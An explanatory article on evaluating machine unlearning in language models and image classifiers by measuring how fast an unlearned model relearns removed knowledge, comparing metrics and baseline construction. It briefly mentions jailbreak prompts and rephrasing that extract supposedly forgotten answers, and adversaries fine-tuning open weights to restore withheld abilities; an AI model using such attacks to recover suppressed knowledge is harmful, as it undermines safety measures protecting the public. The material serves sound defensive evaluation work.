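# Measuring How Fast an Unlearned Model Relearns

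## What relearning speed is meant to show

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping its other abilities. Large language models learn from trillions of tokens (words and word fragments) of web text, some of which people later want removed, such as a private person's details, a copyrighted novel, or know-how that could help someone build a weapon. Training a new model without that text would solve the problem but take as much computation as the original training. Unlearning methods aim for nearly the same result by briefly training the finished model further.

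It is hard to check whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model. A model that answers a tester's questions wrongly may still contain the knowledge. In a relearning test, the tester fine-tunes the unlearned model, which means training it a little more on a small, chosen set of data, and records how much fine-tuning it takes for the missing knowledge to return. The tester then gives the same fine-tuning to a model that never saw the unwanted data. If the unlearned model reaches the same score much sooner, it probably still contained some of the knowledge.

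### Two hundred authors who never existed

In *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) set up an unusually clean example of the problem. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. One invented author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, born in Kuwait City in 1956, whose books include *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. The researchers fine-tuned language models on all the pairs. The task is to make such a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors but keep what it learned about the rest.

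Invented people are useful here because their facts have only one source, whereas nobody can list every document that mentions a real novelist. But in Maini and colleagues' first batch of 50 invented authors, which GPT-4 wrote from a loose prompt, most were born between 1970 and 1980 and their book titles were full of "echoes" and "whispers". A model trained on similar text could guess some of these details without seeing the biographies, so the team fixed birthplaces, genres, parents' jobs and title words in advance. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) compares six unlearning methods on it, also because invented biographies leave no doubt about what the model should forget.

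Suppose the task is to forget Al-Kuwaiti and one other author. Their 40 question-answer pairs are the forget set, the data whose influence should go. The other 3,960 pairs are the retain set, on which performance should stay. In the notation of Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, a training procedure A turns a starting model and a dataset into a trained model. Leaving the starting model out for brevity, and writing D for all the data, F for the forget set and R for the retain set:

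- the original model is A(D);
- the unlearned model is U(A(D), R, F), where U is the unlearning method;
- the never-trained model is A(R), which comes from the same starting model and the same procedure, minus the forget set.

Other papers call the never-trained model the retrained, gold-standard or oracle model. Relearning is any fine-tuning of the unlearned model that may bring back the forget-set knowledge.

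A model never trained on the forget set can still get some of it right. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained image classifiers to recognise ten celebrities and then tried to make them forget 100 pictures of one person. A classifier trained without those 100 pictures misclassified only 15.3% of them, since it had seen other pictures of the same face. An unlearning method that pushed the error to 100% would have removed too much. Unlearning should remove the additional information that only the forget set supplies.

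### Suppression and removal

When an unlearned model fails to name *Le Petit Sultan*, unlearning may have removed the fact from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It may instead have only suppressed the fact, so that the weights still carry it but the model doesn't output it. Knowledge that remains in the weights after suppression is called residual knowledge.

The simplest example of suppression is a baseline that Golatkar and colleagues call "hiding". If "9" is removed from the possible outputs of a network that recognises handwritten digits, the network labels every picture of a 9 as some other digit, but its earlier layers still extract the features needed to recognise a 9. On a class that the network was supposed to forget, hiding produced an error of 100%, the same as a classifier trained without that class.

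A language model may refuse every question about a given person, but as Maini and colleagues point out, the refusals do not show whether the facts can still be extracted. An unlearning method may also change the model's output only for wording close to what was used in training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) lists studies in which unlearned models gave supposedly forgotten answers after a question was rephrased, translated or combined with a jailbreak prompt (text designed to get round a model's restrictions).

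Questions also fall short for a more general reason. *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020), a follow-up by the group behind the celebrity experiment, notes that large networks have a sizeable "null space" of directions in which the weights can move a long way while the outputs hardly change. Two models can therefore give the same answers to every question in a test and still have quite different weights. A correct answer about Al-Kuwaiti's books shows that the knowledge survived, if the model could not have guessed it, but a wrong answer could mean that the knowledge was either suppressed or removed.

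More sensitive output tests can detect some of the knowledge that simpler ones miss, but not all of it. Maini and colleagues use the truth ratio, which divides the average probability the model assigns to several false answers by the probability it assigns to a paraphrase of the true one. This detects when a model has stopped producing the right answer but still rates it above the wrong ones. But the ratio measures only outputs, so an unlearning method could pass by making those probabilities similar without removing the knowledge. Even a model built to copy the outputs of one never trained on the material needs a further check, which is why *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tests such copies with 500 steps of relearning.

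### From speed to residual knowledge

Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps, each of which reduces the error on the fine-tuning data. If the weights still link Al-Kuwaiti to *Le Petit Sultan* and unlearning has only blocked the output, a few steps may be enough to restore it. If the link is gone, fine-tuning has to build it from scratch, which should take longer. Golatkar and colleagues write that when a model quickly recovers good accuracy on the forgotten data, information about those data is "likely still present in the weights".

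Their own results show why it is worth testing relearning as well as error rates. One baseline, which they call negative gradient, trains the network to increase its error on the forget set. When the task was to forget one celebrity entirely, the resulting classifier matched one never trained on that person on every error rate they measured, with 18.4% error on test images, 100% on the forgotten person and 0% on the rest of the training data. But in the relearning runs, all the baselines quickly returned to perfect performance on the forgotten data. Networks treated with their own methods, which add noise to the weights, relearned more slowly and came closer to the never-trained model, but had about 3% error on faces they should have kept. These were small networks, and the error rates are averages over three runs.

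If the fine-tuning data contain the answers, any working model will eventually learn them, so the only useful evidence is the difference in speed between the unlearned model and a model that had never seen them. If the data don't contain the answers, recovery itself is evidence that the unlearned model retained them, because a model that had never seen them couldn't learn them from the fine-tuning data.

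Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, ran a test of this kind on the invented authors. The original model completed a sentence about Al-Kuwaiti's most famous books with *Le Petit Sultan*. After unlearning, the same prompt produced "Tensor Law". Fine-tuning the model on question-answer pairs that mentioned only *Promise by the Seine* brought *Le Petit Sultan* back. The researchers had checked that the fine-tuning text was not enough to infer the missing title, so they could call the result relearning rather than learning.

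Siddiqui and colleagues add a comparison with a classifier never trained on the forgotten pictures. They made an image classifier forget a set of unusual airplane pictures, after which its accuracy on them was around 50%. When they then fine-tuned it on the retain set alone, its accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%. The never-trained classifier stayed at 50% under the same fine-tuning, so the recovered accuracy probably came from information left in the unlearned classifier's weights. The gap appeared only for unusual pictures. On typical airplanes the two classifiers behaved alike, so a forget set of easy examples would have hidden the failure.

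Golatkar and colleagues also state the logic in general form. Let f be any measurement made from a model's weights, such as its error rate or the time it takes to relearn. Because training involves chance, f varies between training runs. Forgetting is complete with respect to f when f has the same distribution for unlearned models as for models trained without the forget set. (The definition allows some fixed processing of the latter models first, such as adding noise, as long as it doesn't use the forget set.) They prove that, for any f, the gap between these two distributions is no larger than the gap between the distributions of the weights themselves, where both gaps are measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

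If an unlearned model reliably relearns a task faster or slower than a never-trained model learns it, the two models' weights differ. Faster relearning suggests that the difference helps with the forgotten task. Equal speed means only that this one measurement found no difference, so testers should expect to catch failures more often than they can certify successes. Maini and colleagues cite a proof that in certain scenarios nobody can audit unlearning, even with a record of the whole training run.

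One assumption behind the inference from speed is that the comparison is fair. The two models need the same architecture and training history apart from the forget set, and the same fine-tuning data, settings and test questions. Small differences can change the result, as Yoon and colleagues showed by rerunning experiments from BLUR, a benchmark on which fine-tuning data closer to the forgotten topic had seemed to bring back more of the forgotten knowledge. Each model had trained for one pass through its dataset, and because the datasets differed in size, some models received more weight updates than others. When they equalized the number of updates and used the best score during training instead of the final one, most of the advantage of on-topic data disappeared. BLUR compared datasets, but unequal numbers of updates would distort a comparison of models in the same way.

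The other assumption, that only residual knowledge explains the difference in speed, is harder to defend. An unlearning method can damage a model so badly that it trains slowly on anything, and this slowness can be mistaken for removal of the knowledge. The wording of the fine-tuning data also has a large effect. Yoon and colleagues made a model forget ten invented authors, then tested whether fine-tuning would restore its ability to give their full names. They fine-tuned it either on other questions about the same authors or on full-name questions about different authors. When the model had been made to forget with 50 steps of reverse training, the questions about the same authors restored none of the names, even after many updates and even though the names appear in that data. The full-name questions about different authors restored the forgotten names after a few updates.

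Those names must have come from the weights, so this experiment still supports the claim that some knowledge remains. But it weakens the case for using relearning speed to measure *how much* remains, since the same unlearned model was fast or slow depending on the pattern of the sentences. A tester who had tried only the questions about the same authors would have concluded that the names were gone.

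### Deleting data and withholding abilities

People run relearning tests for two purposes, and they need different things from them.

One purpose of measuring relearning speed is to check whether data has been deleted. Privacy laws in several places include some form of a right to be forgotten, and authors and publishers object to models that reproduce their books. Maini and colleagues give the example of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants to be removed from the model. The natural standard is the never-trained model, meaning the one that would have existed had the article not been in the training data. Any reliable gap in relearning speed between the unlearned model and this one counts against the deletion, even if no outsider could exploit it. The tester can fine-tune on the forget set itself, because the test is for any remaining trace.

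The other purpose is to withhold a dangerous ability from a model whose weights the developer publishes. Hu and colleagues note that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can fine-tune such a model, and that some companies sell fine-tuning access to models whose weights stay private. For this purpose, the developer cares how much data, skill and computation an adversary needs to restore the ability to a useful level. A test with one convenient dataset and one learning rate gives little assurance, since the adversary can try others. It is also not enough for the unlearned model to relearn no faster than a model never trained on the dangerous material, if both can do so in an afternoon.

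The never-trained model is also harder to define in this case. Siddiqui and colleagues explain that a developer may want to remove the capability to make biological weapons but keep general biology, and that there is no clear line between the two and no practical way to find every training text that contributed. A language model can also combine permitted facts into a forbidden conclusion, which is not really a failure of unlearning. They used image classifiers because the forget set is a list of pictures and the networks are small enough to retrain from scratch.

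### From image classifiers to language models

Relearning speed was first used as a measure for image classifiers. In 2019, Golatkar and colleagues introduced "re-learn time" as one of several readouts. It is the number of epochs, or full passes through the data, that an unlearned network needs before its loss (its training error) on the forgotten images falls to a fixed threshold. *Forgetting Outside the Box* based the threshold on the original model's loss on the forget set, fine-tuned on the complete dataset, including the forgotten images, and described relearn time as a proxy for the information left in the weights. The experiments were tiny by present standards, with 25 images to forget out of 500. Later work on image classifiers adopted the measure with varying thresholds and units.

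Work on language models followed in 2024 and used a different measure. The image researchers had fine-tuned on the forgotten data and measured how long relearning took. Language model researchers mostly fixed the amount of fine-tuning and measured how much of the forgotten knowledge came back, and they soon began to worry about what the fine-tuning text contained. Lynch and colleagues (2024) had used the first three Harry Potter books to test a model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter. Hu and colleagues objected that those books answer some of the test questions outright, so they insisted on using related text without the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024) found that even fine-tuning on unrelated subjects such as chemistry could undo the unlearning of business questions.

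Hu and colleagues also found that more relearning does not always recover more. On the invented authors, success fell again once relearning ran past 40 steps, so a single measurement at a fixed step can miss the peak. Recovery also depended on how deep the unlearning had gone. Keywords returned in more than 70% of cases after light unlearning, and less often after deeper unlearning. Relearning speed is still used as a measure. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran, 2026) proposes a new metric of how quickly a model relearns forgotten data, and an unlearning method designed to lengthen the delay.

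## Choosing the quantity to report

The tester fine-tunes the unlearned model, stops at intervals to score it on the forgotten knowledge, and plots the scores against the amount of fine-tuning. Researchers usually reduce this relearning curve to a single number so that they can rank unlearning methods. Which number they choose can affect both the ranking and whether a method seems to have worked at all.

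Take an invented example. Someone has used two unlearning methods, A and B, to make copies of the same original model forget a topic, which gives model A and model B. The tester also has a never-trained model. On a test with four options per question all three start at 25%, which is what guessing would give. The tester gives all three the same fine-tuning for 400 steps (one step is one update of the weights) and records their accuracy, in percent, at five points:

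| Steps | Never-trained model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 50 | 30 | 52 | 27 |
| 100 | 38 | 58 | 33 |
| 200 | 50 | 60 | 61 |
| 400 | 62 | 61 | 68 |

Model A regains most of its accuracy within 50 steps and then levels off at around 60%. Model B hardly improves for 100 steps, then climbs steeply and ends above the other two. The never-trained model improves gradually throughout. In the formulas below, a(t) is a model's score after t steps and T is the last step of the run. The example uses straight lines between the recorded points.

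### Steps to target

The oldest measure is the number of steps that a model needs to reach a target score, written τ:

steps to target = the smallest t for which a(t) ≥ τ

Golatkar and colleagues' re-learn time is a measure of this kind, except that they counted epochs and set the target as a loss. With a target of 60%, the never-trained model needs about 367 steps, model A needs 200 and model B needs 196. Both unlearned models relearn much faster than the never-trained one, and they seem about equal. With a target of 55%, the counts are about 283, 75 and 179, so model A relearns more than twice as fast as model B. With a target of 40%, they are about 117, 28 and 125, and model B seems to have forgotten the topic completely, since it takes slightly longer than the never-trained model.

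The measure records only when the curve crosses one threshold. A count of 196 steps to 60% doesn't show that model B later reached 68%, or that it performed close to chance for the first 100 steps.

The count also depends on how often the tester scores the model. A tester who scored at the same five points but didn't interpolate between them would report 400, 200 and 200 steps to 60%. Interpolation is better, but a curve that rises from 33% to 61% between two tests could have crossed 60% almost anywhere between them, so it helps to test often where the curve is steep.

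Relearning curves don't always rise. Hu and colleagues saw recovery fall again after 40 steps, and scores also vary by chance because a test has a limited number of questions. On a 100-question test, a model whose true accuracy is 58% will score 60% or more over a third of the time. If the tester records the first time the score reaches the target, frequent testing will make every model seem to relearn a little faster than it does. One remedy is to require the score to stay at or above the target for two or three tests in a row, and to apply the same rule to the never-trained model.

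### Examples, tokens and computation

A step is a unit of the training program, and its size depends on the batch size, which is the number of examples that the model processes before each update. Four conversions turn steps into other units:

- examples processed = steps × batch size
- epochs = examples processed ÷ number of examples in the fine-tuning set
- tokens processed = examples processed × average tokens per example
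- computation ≈ 6 × number of weights × tokens processed

A common rule of thumb for language models that use all their weights on every token counts two arithmetic operations per weight per token for running the text through the model and four for working out how to change the weights.

Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model with 7 billion weights on the 40 question-answer pairs about Al-Kuwaiti and the other forgotten author, with 8 pairs per batch and about 60 tokens per pair. Two hundred steps come to 1,600 examples, 40 epochs, 96,000 tokens and about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations, which one modern data-centre chip can do in seconds. With 32 pairs per batch, 200 steps would come to 6,400 examples and 160 epochs, so two runs with the same step count can differ by a factor of four in the amount of training.

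Converting both runs to examples does not make them comparable either. With 1,600 examples, a run with a batch size of 8 makes 200 updates, while a run with a batch size of 32 makes only 50. Each of the 50 is more reliable, because a larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of which way the weights should move. Depending on the learning rate and the data, the 50 updates may achieve nearly as much as the 200 or far less, and no formula converts one count into the other. Yoon and colleagues' rerun of the BLUR experiments showed how much unequal numbers of updates can matter.

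Steps are a natural unit for comparing models under identical settings. Tokens or computation are more useful for estimating the resources an adversary would need for relearning. Some earlier work on image classifiers reported relearning time in seconds, which also depends on the hardware. The tester should use the same batch size for the unlearned and never-trained models, and should convert between steps, tokens and computation only to describe a run, not to correct for differences between runs.

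The number of *distinct* examples is a separate quantity. Someone trying to restore an ability has to find the fine-tuning data first, and repeating 40 pairs 40 times takes far less data than going through 1,600 pairs once.

### The score at a fixed budget

The fixed-budget score a(b) is the score after a set number of steps b. It is convenient because every run yields a number, whether or not the model relearns the knowledge.

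In the example, a tester with a budget of 100 steps would find 38% for the never-trained model, 58% for model A and 33% for model B, and would conclude that method A had clearly failed and that method B worked at least as well as training without the topic. A tester with a budget of 400 steps would find 62%, 61% and 68%, and would conclude the opposite. Model A would look like the never-trained model, though it had relearned most of the topic before the never-trained model had learned much.

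The same problem arises outside unlearning, when deciding which pretrained network provides the most useful features for learning a new task. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) plot the loss on new data against the number of training examples and call the result a loss-data curve. If the curves for two networks cross, which network has the better features depends on the dataset size at which they are compared.

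They checked that this happens with real data by training small networks to recognise handwritten digits from three kinds of input. With 60 labelled digits, features from an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct the digit images) gave the lowest loss, 0.70, against 0.88 for features from a network trained on photographs and 1.54 for raw pixels. With 31,936 digits, the autoencoder features gave the highest loss, 0.13, against 0.10 for raw pixels and 0.05 for the photograph features.

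Whitney and colleagues also construct a case that shows why the reversal happens. Each example's label depends on a secret rule about a string of d bits. One learner receives a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong, and another receives the string. The first learner does fairly well from the start but never improves. The second can do little until it has at least d examples, when it can work out the rule and make no more mistakes. A comparison therefore favours the first learner well below d examples and the second well above d. Models A and B differ in much the same way, since A quickly reaches a partial answer and B takes longer but ends up with more.

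Their alternative is to fix the loss instead of the amount of data. The ε-sample complexity is the smallest number of examples n at which the expected loss L(n) is no greater than a chosen tolerance ε:

ε-sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

At ε = 0.1, the photograph features needed 3,395 digits, raw pixels needed all 31,936, and the autoencoder features needed more than were available. When only 60 digits were available, the result for all three was "more than 60", which is correct and prevents a premature choice among them.

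Steps to target applies the same idea to a relearning curve. Each point on a loss-data curve comes from a separate training run on n distinct examples, but all the points on a relearning curve come from a single run that may reuse examples. To find out how much data an adversary would have to collect, a tester would need to repeat the relearning run with fine-tuning sets of several sizes.

Some researchers subtract the starting score from the fixed-budget score, which creates another problem. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) tried to make models that take both images and text forget what certain people look like while keeping the written facts about them. They then fine-tuned the models on a fraction of the forgotten images for five epochs and reported the "accuracy gap", which is accuracy after relearning minus accuracy before.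 A smaller gap is meant to indicate more robust unlearning. The gap was 1.3 points for their own method, 4.3 for MANU and 8.3 for MMUnlearner.

This measure favors methods that remove less knowledge, since a method that removed nothing would have a gap of about zero. It makes MANU look about twice as robust as MMUnlearner, but the MANU model had less to regain and still scored higher at the end. It went from 38.6% to 42.9%, while the MMUnlearner model went from 29.1% to 37.4%. The final figure also misses the MANU model's peak of 44.6% after the third epoch. The five-epoch comparison covers only the three unlearning methods, so it can't show how much of each rise a never-trained model would also have shown on the same images.

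### Areas

Since a single point on the curve can mislead, a tester might average over all of it. The mean score over the run is the area under the curve divided by its length:

mean score = (1/T) × ∫ a(t) dt, from 0 to T

In the example, the mean is 46.7% for the never-trained model, 56.7% for model A and 51.0% for model B. Both unlearned models are above the never-trained model, and A is above B. Most people would rank the three curves the same way by eye.

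The mean still depends on where the run stops. Over the first 100 steps, the means are 30.8%, 46.8% and 28.0%, and model B is again below the never-trained model. A curve that rises early to a middling score can also have the same mean as one that rises late to a high score.

A related measure is the area between the relearning curve and its end point:

area to end point = ∫ [a(T) − a(t)] dt, from 0 to T

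A larger area means slower relearning, but the comparison can be badly misleading if each model's area is measured against its own end point. Measured that way and divided by T, the area is 15.3 points for the never-trained model, 4.3 for model A and 17.0 for model B. Model B looks slower than the never-trained model only because it finished higher and so had further to climb. All the curves therefore need the same reference line.

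One good choice for that line is the target score. Whitney and colleagues propose a measure called surplus description length, which adds up how far the loss exceeds ε at each dataset size and counts nothing once the loss is below ε. The version for a relearning curve is the shortfall below the target:

shortfall = ∫ max(0, τ − a(t)) dt

With a target of 60%, the shortfalls in the example are about 5,360 for the never-trained model, 1,430 for model A and 4,500 for model B, in percentage points times steps. Models A and B took almost exactly the same number of steps to reach 60%, but B's shortfall is about three times A's because A was close to the target for most of that time. Once a model reaches the target and stays there, a longer run doesn't change its shortfall. The shortfall doesn't measure anything above the target, including model B's final 68%.

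### Relearning convergence delay

Tran defines an area of this kind with infinite time to run. Let Φ(t) be the model's error on the forget set after it has trained on the forget set for time t. The error can be the loss, or one minus the accuracy. Let Φ* be the error of a model fully trained on the forget set. Then:

relearning convergence delay = ∫ [Φ(t) − Φ*] dt, from 0 to ∞

A large delay means that the error stayed high for a long time. Since nobody can fine-tune forever, the practical version is a sum over K rounds of training:

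delay over K rounds = Σ [Φ(t) − Φ*], for t from 0 to K

For image classifiers, Tran fine-tuned each model on the forget set for 100 epochs with 128 images per batch, then summed one minus the accuracy at each epoch, which amounts to setting Φ* to zero. In one comparison, the never-trained model scored 44.91, and a model that had only continued training on the retain set scored 4.32. Dividing by 100 makes these scores easier to read because it gives the average error over the run, about 45% and 4%. Two other unlearning methods scored 30.82 and 8.37.

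In this form, the delay is equivalent to the mean score. In the invented example, the average errors would be 53.3% for the never-trained model, 43.3% for model A and 49.0% for model B, each of which is 100% minus the mean accuracy. The delay therefore depends on where the run stops, just as the mean score does.

Tran also proves an upper bound on the delay, for fine-tuning by plain gradient descent (moving all the weights a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss fastest):

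0 ≤ delay ≤ (λ₁/λ_d) × (L₀ − L*)

Here L₀ is the unlearned model's loss on the forget set before relearning, L* is the lowest loss that training can reach, and the loss gap is L₀ − L*. λ₁ and λ_d are the curvature of the loss in its most and least sharply curved directions, where a direction is some combined change to the weights. Formally, they are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives. The condition number is λ₁/λ_d.

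The condition number matters because gradient descent uses one step size for all directions. In a long, narrow valley with steep sides and a nearly level floor, steps have to be short to avoid overshooting from one side to the other, and short steps make slow progress along the floor. If there are two directions, with curvatures of 100 and 1, the condition number is 100. A step size of 1/100 removes all the error in the steep direction in one step. In the shallow direction, each step covers 1% of the remaining distance, so getting halfway takes about 69 steps.

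The proof uses a step size of 1/λ₁, with which each step reduces the loss by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2λ₁. That squared length is at least 2λ_d times the remaining gap between the loss and its minimum L*, so each step closes at least a fraction λ_d/λ₁ of the gap. After t steps, the gap is at most (L₀ − L*) × exp(−t × λ_d/λ₁), and the area under that curve is the bound.

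Tran's derivation assumes that the loss is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on the loss surface never passes below the surface, so there are no separate valleys to get stuck in. A more general version of the bound requires the curvature to lie between two positive constants, μ and β, at every setting of the weights, and replaces the condition number with β/μ. Tran also assumes that training always reaches the same best weights from any starting point, and that the condition number never rises during training. The derivation also treats the loss as a quadratic function, for which the curvature is the same everywhere.

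Neural networks don't satisfy these conditions. Their loss surfaces are not convex, and the curvature in the null space of a large network is close to zero, which makes the condition number very large and the bound too loose to predict anything.

Even where the assumptions hold, an upper bound is the wrong kind of guarantee for a defender, who wants to know the least time relearning could take. In the two-direction example with a loss gap of 2, the bound on the delay is 200. The true delay (the sum of the gap before each step) is about 100 if the whole gap lies in the shallow direction. If the whole gap lies in the steep direction, relearning finishes in one step and the delay is 2. The condition number and the loss gap are the same in both cases.

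Tran designs an unlearning method to raise the upper bound on the relearning delay. It directly raises the loss on the forget set and repeatedly mixes random noise into the weights to raise the condition number. Neither change necessarily removes knowledge, and a poorly conditioned model may relearn slowly for reasons unrelated to forgetting. The method produced long delays on image classifiers. On Stable Diffusion, an image generator, Tran used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. There, adding both changes to two existing unlearning methods shortened the delay, from 538.0 to 517.2 for one and from 530.4 to 506.5 for the other. Tran acknowledges that the approach works less well under Adam, which, unlike plain gradient descent, is commonly used to train language models.

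Replacing infinity with K also needs more care than the theory suggests. Tran shows that the truncation error from stopping after K steps shrinks exponentially with K, but the exponent in the proof is K divided by the condition number. With a condition number of 1,000 and 100 steps, the bound on the omitted part is still about 90% of the bound on the whole delay. A tester can check for this in the data without computing any curvature. If the model's error is still falling at the end of the run, the sum depends heavily on the stopping point.

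### The ratio to the never-trained model

All the measures so far describe one model at a time, and a count such as 200 steps means little until the never-trained model's count stands beside it. The simplest comparison is a ratio:

relearning ratio = steps to target for the unlearned model ÷ steps to target for the never-trained model

A ratio of 1 means the two took equally long. A ratio well below 1 suggests the unlearned model still had some of the knowledge. In the example with a target of 55%, the ratio is about 0.26 for model A and 0.63 for model B.

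Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022) call a ratio of this kind the Anamnesis Index in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, which studies how to make image classifiers forget whole classes without access to any of the training data. They noticed that some unlearned models regained much of their accuracy in very few steps but took a long time to match the original model, much as model A does. Measuring the time to reach the original accuracy would have made these models look slow to relearn. So they count the batches until a model comes within a margin α of the original model's accuracy on the forgotten classes, and divide the unlearned model's count by the never-trained model's. They suggest a margin of 5 to 10% and use 5%. When one network had to forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the index was 0.81 for their preferred method and 0.11 for a simpler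 baseline, which relearned the class in about a tenth as many batches as the never-trained model.

Chundawat and colleagues treat high values as a warning too, because an index far above 1 may mean that unlearning changed the weights so drastically that an observer could tell something had been removed. Tran instead treats a longer delay as better and tries to maximise it. The ratio should be close to 1 when the goal is to delete data, but a higher ratio is better when the goal is to withhold an ability, provided that it holds when the fine-tuning settings change.

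A ratio is unreliable when its denominator is, as some of Chundawat and colleagues' own results show. On two other network designs, their preferred method had index values of 211, 212 and 143. They attribute this to the never-trained model reaching the target in a single epoch. If it had needed two epochs, 211 would have been about 106. The opposite error, which is worse, appeared on handwritten digits, where the baseline left one network with 99.37% accuracy on the digit it was supposed to forget, against 99.59% before unlearning. This network still received an index of 1, the ideal value, probably because both models took one epoch, the shortest time that could be recorded.

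Scoring the models every few steps instead of once per epoch would fix much of this. It also helps to report both step counts with the ratio, because 0.5 could mean 5 steps against 10 or 5,000 against 10,000. A difference between 5 and 10 steps might be due to chance, and 5,000 steps is far more work for an adversary than 5.

### Setting the target score

The tester should choose the target before looking at the curves, because the counts in the example depend so heavily on it. Otherwise, the tester can usually find a target that makes their preferred method look better than it is.

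The target has to be clearly above the starting score and below the level where the curves flatten out. If it is too close to the starting score, a model can reach it with a few lucky answers. If it is too close to the top, the number of steps depends on tiny differences in accuracy. In the example, model A stops at 61% and so misses a target of 62%, which the never-trained model reaches at step 400. Model A's ratio is then above 1, so it appears to relearn the topic more slowly than a model that has never seen it. With a target of 55%, its ratio was 0.26.

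For deletion, a reasonable rule is to set the target a margin below the original model's accuracy, as the Anamnesis Index does. Chundawat and colleagues warn that a wide margin pushes the ratio towards 1 and a narrow one makes it unstable. The tester also has to say whether the margin is in percentage points or is a percentage of the original accuracy. Suppose the original model in the example scored 64%. A margin of five percentage points puts the target at 59% and model A's ratio at 0.43. A margin of 5% of the original accuracy is 3.2 points, which puts the target at 60.8% and the ratio at 0.95.

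Whitney and colleagues suggest setting the target, ε, from a model trained on the full dataset, so that it is known to be attainable. For relearning, the equivalent is to fine-tune a never-trained model for a long time in a pilot run and set the target somewhat below the level where its score settles. A developer who wants to withhold an ability could better base the target on the score at which the model would become helpful to someone with bad intentions. Whitney and colleagues similarly give the example of an object detector for which 80% accuracy is good enough. It is also useful to know if a never-trained model can't reach the chosen score with the available data.

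Using two or three targets requires no extra runs. If the ratio is about the same at each target, the choice of target didn't matter much. If it differs, the curves have different shapes, and the reader needs to see them.

### Runs that never reach the target

Some models will fail to reach the target within the budget. Dropping those runs would remove the cases in which relearning was hardest, and recording the budget as the result would make relearning look faster than it was. If the budget is 400 steps, the accurate entry is "more than 400 steps", which still puts a bound on the ratio.

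If only the never-trained model reaches the target within the budget, the ratio is greater than the budget divided by that model's step count. If only the unlearned model reaches it, the ratio is less than the unlearned model's step count divided by the budget. With a target of 65%, for example, model B takes about 314 steps and the never-trained model doesn't get there in 400, so model B's ratio is below 0.79. Model A doesn't reach 65% in 400 steps either, so the runs give no bound on its ratio. In that case, the tester can extend both runs or use a lower target.

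If the fine-tuning data don't contain the answers to the test questions, a never-trained model may stay near its starting score however long it trains, as Siddiqui and colleagues' classifier did on the unusual airplanes. When only the unlearned model can reach the target score, there is no ratio of steps to compute, so the result to report is the gap between the two models' scores at several training budgets.

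### What to report together

A report should first show the relearning curves for the unlearned and never-trained models on the same axes, with the tested points and the spread between repeated runs marked. The other quantities in this list can be calculated from the curves, and a reader who doubts the choice of target or budget can try another.

The tester should use the curves to report the number of steps needed to reach at least two targets set in advance, with the ratio at each target and the counts behind it. The same table should give the batch size, the number of distinct examples and the total tokens, since the step counts can't be interpreted without them. It should also include the scores at an early and a late budget and the highest score reached, to show what happens on either side of the targets. If a ranking needs one number, the shortfall below a shared target is better than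 the final score, because it distinguishes quick partial recovery from slow recovery and doesn't change when someone trains for longer.

The result for the invented example could be written up as follows. Model A reached 55% in 75 steps and 60% in 200, compared with 283 and 367 steps for the never-trained model. It then levelled off at 61%. Model B was slower than the never-trained model up to 40%, but it reached 55% in 179 steps and 60% in 196, and finished at 68%, compared with 62% for the never-trained model. Neither model relearns like one that never saw the topic, and model B would be more worrying to someone who expects an adversary to train for more than 200 steps.

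## Building the never-trained model for comparison

A badly built never-trained model distorts the relearning ratio as much as a badly run test does. The most faithful way to build the model is to repeat the original training without the forget set, but few testers have the resources to do that for a language model. They can instead pretrain a smaller model on filtered text, work with invented facts that were introduced late in training, or use a stand-in for the never-trained model.

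### Retraining without the forget set

The tester deletes the forget set from the training data and reruns the original training code from the same starting point with the same settings. If the tester can list every example to delete, the resulting model is A(R) by definition.

Retraining a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²² operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. One retrained model may also be too few, because training involves chance. The guidelines for a 2023 unlearning competition at the NeurIPS conference called for more than 500 copies of the model, so the organisers could compare the spread of outputs among unlearned and retrained networks. Maini and colleagues rule this out for language models as too expensive.

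Removing the forget set shortens the training run, so the tester has to decide whether to replace it with other text. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* does it both ways. In one experiment, the original model trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the never-trained model trained on only the English. In the other, the forget set was multiplication and division, and extra English web text replaced it so that both models trained for 1,000 steps. A shorter run may leave the never-trained model weaker in general, while replacement text may make it stronger by giving it more training on everything else. For a deletion request, the shorter run is closer to what would have happened without the data. Replacement text is a better fit when a developer wants to withhold an ability, because the developer would probably have used the whole computing budget anyway. When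 the forget set is 40 question-answer pairs out of 4,000, the choice makes little difference.

### Listed examples and whole topics

When the forget set is a list of examples, "never trained" means exactly that the model was trained without any of them. Al-Kuwaiti's biography exists only in 20 question-answer pairs, so a model trained without those pairs has had no training data about him.

Nobody can list every document that would teach a model some biology. A history of brewing explains some fermentation, a news report about a vaccine explains some immunology, and a chemistry page describes proteins. Famous people pose the same problem. Maini and colleagues ask what it would mean to forget a former US president or a pop star who appears in documents of every kind.

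A tester who removes every document about a topic may still leave in text that teaches it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that picked up basic French from English documents that only occasionally quoted a few words of French. They add that some text improves an ability without containing any of the knowledge that a filter targets.

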